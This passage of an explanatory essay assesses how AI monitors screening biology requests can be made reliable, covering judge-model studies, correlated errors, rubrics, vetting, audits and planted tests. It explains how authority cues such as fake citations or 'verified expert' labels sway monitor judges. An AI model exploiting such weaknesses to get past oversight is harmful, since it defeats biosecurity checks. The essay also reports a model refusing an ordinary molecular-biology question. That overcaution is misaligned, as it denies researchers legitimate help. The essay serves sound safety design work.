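The organisers call the new rules experiments, and it is too early to judge this one because authors won't learn the committee's decisions until February 1, 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*. Even then, it will be hard to tell what the videos contributed, because the conference also ended anonymity, limited authors to five papers each and made submissions public. A recorded talk is also a weaker test of understanding than a conversation, since nobody can interrupt it with a question, and an author who understands a proof may still be wrong about whether it is correct.

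The rule would carry over to vetting the people who use an AI system, because an applicant for access to a powerful biology model could explain the planned work in a video call. It would not help much with AI agents, because an agent can probably explain a harmful plan as fluently as a harmless one, and reviewers have more reason to doubt its purpose than its understanding.

### Checking outside records

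A quick search of the Food and Drug Administration's database would have exposed the false clearance that Coast IRB accepted. Databases like this are useful because the applicant doesn't control them. Software can search them in seconds, so a monitor could check every claim of this kind, not just the suspicious ones.

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested how a model should compare a text with a record. Each judge model received a question, a reliable reference answer and a second answer, and had to decide whether the reference fully supported the second answer. In one set of 400 answers, 200 were copies of the reference and 200 left out half of its content. Some judges listed the answer's claims and looked for each one in the reference, others followed a general set of criteria, and the rest listed the reference's points and checked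 whether the answer covered them.

| Judge | Listing the answer's claims | General criteria | Listing the reference's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% correct | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

A judge that checks an incomplete answer claim by claim can confirm every claim and still miss what the answer leaves out. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 percent of the incomplete answers when it worked this way, compared with 87 percent when it started from the reference. A reviewer of the protocol for GAO's gel could have made the same mistake by verifying every statement without noticing that the protocol didn't identify 97.5 percent of the product.

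The best method depends on the type of error. When the bad answers contradicted the reference rather than leaving things out, listing the answer's claims worked at least as well as using general criteria. Listing the claims also worked better than the general criteria on 60 answers that Zhang labelled by a looser standard of completeness.

In this experiment, the judges received the right reference and could trust it. A real monitor would have to find the right record, which might be incomplete or false. For example, a Department of Health and Human Services register listed an ethics board whose president was a dog.

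When there is no record to check a claim against, a developer can warn the monitor about signs of authority. Yin, Wu and colleagues tested such warnings in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), using 500 pairs of answers to general-knowledge questions. They added invented citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer in each pair and left the right one plain. Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8 percent of the time, and a small Gemma 4 model chose it 51.0 percent of the time, which is about chance. With a warning, these figures rose to 90.6 and 74.8 percent.

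Asking the judge to look for bias after it had decided was less effective than the warning. Of the 106 questions that Opus got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the later review corrected 28. In the later review, Opus typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still described its judgment as unbiased.

These gains probably overstate the value of a warning. The wrong answer always had the citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored 100 percent. Real applicants often cite real papers, and a monitor that distrusted all citations would wrongly refuse many legitimate proposals. Brown and colleagues did test this kind of trade-off, and found that a warning made a judge ignore correct notes as well as false ones.

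### Fixed questions, answered part by part

A third of the English ethics committees that reviewed the herbal medicine trial recorded nothing about the danger that infections would worsen and side effects would be missed. A form that required an answer on this point would have made them all consider it. Fixed questions also make it harder for impressive writing in one part of a proposal to raise the reviewer's opinion of the rest.

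Models seem to benefit too. The model that reviewed British grant proposals caught more planted flaws when it read each proposal section by section. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for testing AI agents, scores each answer against a checklist that its developers fixed in advance. The checklist raised the correlation between different model judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. But judges can agree because they make the same mistake, and the developers had not yet compared the scores with those of human experts.

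*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence because the researchers knew the right answers. They wrote reports on security problems in imaginary computer systems and planted errors in some of the reports, such as a missed problem or an invented one. Claude models then judged the reports.

When the judges could give a verdict however they liked, they passed every correct report but also most of the reports that had missed a problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all of the flawed reports. When a report had to pass all six yes-or-no questions that the researchers had written for each system, Sonnet caught every flawed report and still passed 96 percent of the correct ones. With twelve questions that a model had written, it again caught every flawed report but passed only 4 percent of the correct ones.

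Most of the model's questions that correct reports failed were checks for things nobody had asked for, such as advice on fixing the problem. Using a different Claude model as the judge changed these results by only a few percentage points, so the choice of questions mattered far more than the judge.

Even sensible questions can cause many false refusals together. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5 percent of good proposals, independently of the others, the share that passes all ten is

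$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

About 40 percent of good proposals would fail, even though each question looks reasonable on its own. Among the 10,000 requests in the earlier example, that would mean about 4,000 false alarms. One remedy is to let a proposal pass despite one "no". With another set of model-written questions, this raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6 to 69.4 percent. A hazard monitor couldn't apply that rule to every question, since one "no" might be the only sign of danger.

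Asgari and colleagues found that asking a model to improve the questions made them worse. In one case, a good set included an open question about whether the report had left out any other real weakness. The model deleted this question as "vague", and the share of unexpected omissions that the judges caught then fell from 100 percent to between 8 and 25 percent.

To find out which questions were worth keeping, the researchers divided the responsibility for each failed report equally among the questions it had failed. If report $i$ fails a set of questions $F_i$, each of them receives

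$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|F_i|}.$$

Questions that fail a report share the credit if the report is flawed and the blame if it is correct. If only one question fails a flawed report, it gets all the credit, because the report would have passed without it. The model deleted 186 questions in its revisions. Of these, 78 had caught an error that no other question caught, and only two had received any blame.

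People who know the hazards should therefore write the monitor's questions, including at least one open question about what is missing. Developers should also test every change on both known good requests and known bad ones. With those precautions, this practice is better supported by tests on models than any of the others except planted test cases.

### Separate readers with different roles

An ethics committee has both scientists and lay members so that one member can notice what another misses. In practice, the members often depend on a lead reviewer, which removes much of the benefit. Models have a similar problem, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

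Suppose two readers each miss 30 percent of hazardous proposals, and a proposal gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of hazardous proposals will get through. If they always miss the same proposals, 30 percent will get through, so the second reader adds nothing. Two identical copies of a model that receive the same instructions and text can be expected to miss the same proposals, apart from any random variation in their answers.

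Most pairs of readers fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). The models had to pick the better of two answers. On one dataset, which concerned the safety of AI answers, they were wrong 29 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. With that correlation, about 22 percent of the hazardous proposals would get past both readers in the example, which is closer to 30 percent than to 9.

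Using models from different companies did not solve the problem by itself. On a more general dataset, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those of three Gemini models. Changing the style of the instructions did not reliably help either, so asking one model to play several characters probably would not help much. The "council" of five characters that reviewed British grant proposals caught no more flaws than a single reading.

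Larger panels have the same weakness. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The main panel of Hossain and colleagues had ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of instructions each. Their average correlation was 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

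Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. On 51 of the 1,000 questions all nine were wrong, which should have happened less than once if their errors had been independent. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8, so people also share mistakes, but less often. (The comparison favours people somewhat, because human opinion also defined the right answers.)

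Pairing very different models is more promising. The errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only about 0.07 on the general dataset, which would make the joint miss rate in the example about 10 percent. But the small models were much less accurate. A majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies. On the safety dataset, the eleven-model vote did better, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent for the three leading models.

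Letting any reader raise the alarm also produces more false alarms. Two readers who each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless requests will together flag almost 10 percent if their errors are independent. In the example with 10,000 requests, that means nearly 1,000 false alarms. Having the second reader check only what the first has flagged may be better. This reduces false alarms but can't catch hazards that the first reader missed.

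### Vetting the applicant

A fictitious federal agency obtained military equipment because nobody checked that the agency existed. If someone does check, an impostor will find it harder to get an institution to vouch for it than to write a convincing description. A signed attestation gives the signer a reason to check before signing and makes a false statement easier to punish, though it doesn't establish that the proposal is safe.

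AI companies already use this approach for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations that want to use its main models for biological work. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply. Their research purpose must fit their institution's mission, and they must be willing to provide more documents before and after approval. An authorised person signs to confirm that the answers are accurate and complete.

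Giving false or misleading information is a material breach of the contract, and so is failing to report that an answer has changed. The organisation also promises to tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline that the 2026 pathogen policy sets for work that may have become dangerous. It must cover OpenAI's costs if use that violates the terms leads to claims by others, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. That liability gives a university a financial reason to supervise its own staff, which a monitor cannot do from outside.

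OpenAI runs a related scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Their users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything associated with weapons, and OpenAI continues to watch for abuse.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which NTI published in January, proposes a more general system. It covers specialised tools, such as models that design proteins. The checks depend on how dangerous the tool could be and on whether users download the whole model or send requests to a copy that the developer runs. The rules are looser for hosted copies because the developer can watch how people use them.

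| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Identified, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | Identified users with a reason for access | Identified, legitimate users |
| High | Identified users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified users with a reason for access |

At the lowest level of checking, the developer confirms a person's email address or phone number and their affiliation. To establish a reason for access, the developer might also hold a video call, look at official identification and check that the person has published research. For a specific project, the developer verifies the plans, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague at the institution. Carter and Butchello based much of this on how DNA manufacturers screen customers.

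The framework also includes an outcome test. It lists harmful results that someone might achieve with each of eight kinds of tool. Developers use the list to decide how risky their own tool is, much as exporters classify their own products, though the authors recommend involving biosecurity experts.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Nobody appears to have tested these programmes with fictitious applicants, as GAO did with ethics boards, and published the results. There are also two recent reasons for caution. NTI mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although the company had restricted it to vetted partners. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A monitor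 therefore still has to examine what vetted users ask for, because a request is not necessarily safe when it comes from a real scientist.

Developers should also be careful about how they tell a monitor that someone has passed vetting. If the monitor reads "verified expert" next to a request, the words may influence it like any other authority cue. It would be safer for ordinary software to look up the user's status and apply a different set of rules.

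### The cost to legitimate researchers

Vetting exists partly because monitors hinder honest biologists. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. NTI's interviewees made similar complaints about AI tools for computational biology.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example from September. Two researchers asked several models about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did the four models from other developers, and an expert in the method gave the best of these answers 85 percent. According to bede.im, an earlier version of Claude had refused a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes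 of dangerous viruses. This is one person's experience and one main question, but it is hard to see what anyone gained from these refusals.

A vetted institution may avoid such refusals, but not everyone can get vetted. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than an automatic check, to make these decisions. The early partners for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's restricted model for biology, included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific. A three-person laboratory may not have lawyers to review an indemnity clause, as large companies like these do.

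Checking users is also expensive for tool developers. Academic developers may lack the staff to keep doing it for years, so Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms with outside funding. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who serves on promotion committees, adds that universities reward scientists for releasing their tools openly and would give them little credit for a restricted release.

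If getting approval is too slow or difficult, honest researchers may take their questions elsewhere, much as slow decisions made some exporters reluctant to ask for a classification. The monitor would then receive fewer of the doubtful cases it was meant to review.

### Random audits, planted cases and later checks

Under the 2026 pathogen policy, an independent body may audit up to 25 percent of the proposals that investigators have declared harmless. Suppose that five of these declarations are wrong and the auditors choose a quarter of all the proposals at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the five is

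$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76.$$

If the auditors recognise only half of the mislabelled proposals they read, each one has a 12.5 percent chance of discovery, and the chance of finding at least one falls to

$$1 - 0.875^5 \approx 0.49.$$

On average, auditors who recognise every mislabelled proposal they check would find 1.25 of the five, and those who recognise half would find fewer than one. Finding one would alert officials to a problem, but most of the five would go ahead. Audits can still deter people, because a scientist who signs a false statement can't know whether anyone will check it.

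Random audits are less useful for a monitor that sees thousands of requests. In the earlier example, the monitor left about 9,500 requests unflagged, one of which was hazardous. People would have to read nearly 2,400 of these, chosen at random, to have a 25 percent chance of finding the hazardous one. They would do better to concentrate on the riskiest topics and users, and add a small random sample in case they have misjudged where the risk is.

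Planted test cases suit automated monitors much better than human reviewers. The Pentagon's surplus equipment programme ran only seven undercover tests, but a developer can put thousands of test requests through a monitor overnight. The monitor also won't retain information from earlier tests or pass it to other monitors. If it catches all of 50 planted hazards, its true miss rate on hazards of that kind is probably below about 6 percent. If it catches all of 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.3 percent.

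The test set has to include harmless requests too. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, one set of questions caught 98.6 percent of flawed reports but passed only 5.6 percent of correct ones. Its overall accuracy would be 89 percent on a test set in which nine out of ten reports were flawed. With equal numbers of correct and flawed reports, it would be 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Developers should therefore report false approvals and false refusals separately.

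Developers should also repeat the tests whenever the model changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tracks how model reviewers' verdicts on the same papers change from one version to the next. A reviewer's score can change because it notices different faults or judges the same faults more strictly. In one step of the study, GPT-6 Astra rewrote each review as a plain list of points, and a model then rated the paper from that list alone. A developer could use the same method to find out why an updated monitor has started flagging more requests.

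Planted cases contain only the hazards that someone thought of. To find others, a developer needs later checks on use, like the visits that American officials make to the buyers of exported machines. Requests that look harmless one at a time may look suspicious over a month. Carter and Butchello report that even simple records of the number and pattern of a user's requests can reveal unusual behaviour. If users have agreed to the storage, a developer can also recheck stored requests the next year with a better monitor.

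### Liability and outside knowledge

An automated monitor can easily repeat its decisions, so it could check itself in a way that no committee can, by judging each request with and without the user's credentials and explanations. If the verdicts differed, it could refer the request to a person. A changed verdict isn't always a mistake, because the explanation might contain a good reason for approval.

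Another advantage of people is that they can be penalized, unlike a monitor. A scientist who signs a false attestation can lose funding, and two managers at Toshiba Machine received suspended prison sentences. Responsibility for a monitor stays with the people who deploy it, as in the court ruling on the cancelled humanities grants. Those people need to know how the monitor makes its decisions and have the authority to overrule it.

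People also hear things that never appear in an application. For example, people at other companies exposed both Toshiba's machines and the misclassified explosives detectors. A monitor receives information only from the sources its developer connects it to. If people at a conference mention that a laboratory has lost its safety officer, that information will not reach the monitor unless someone who heard it has a way to tell the monitor's operators.

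CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, plans to combine several of these safeguards in an AI system it is building to help design vaccines. It intends to use managed access as the foundation, and to add controls on sensitive data and an automated agent that monitors the whole system and flags possible risks. Users would already have passed a check, so fewer flags should concern strangers. But hazardous requests would also be rarer among vetted users, so most flags could still be false alarms even if the agent is accurate.
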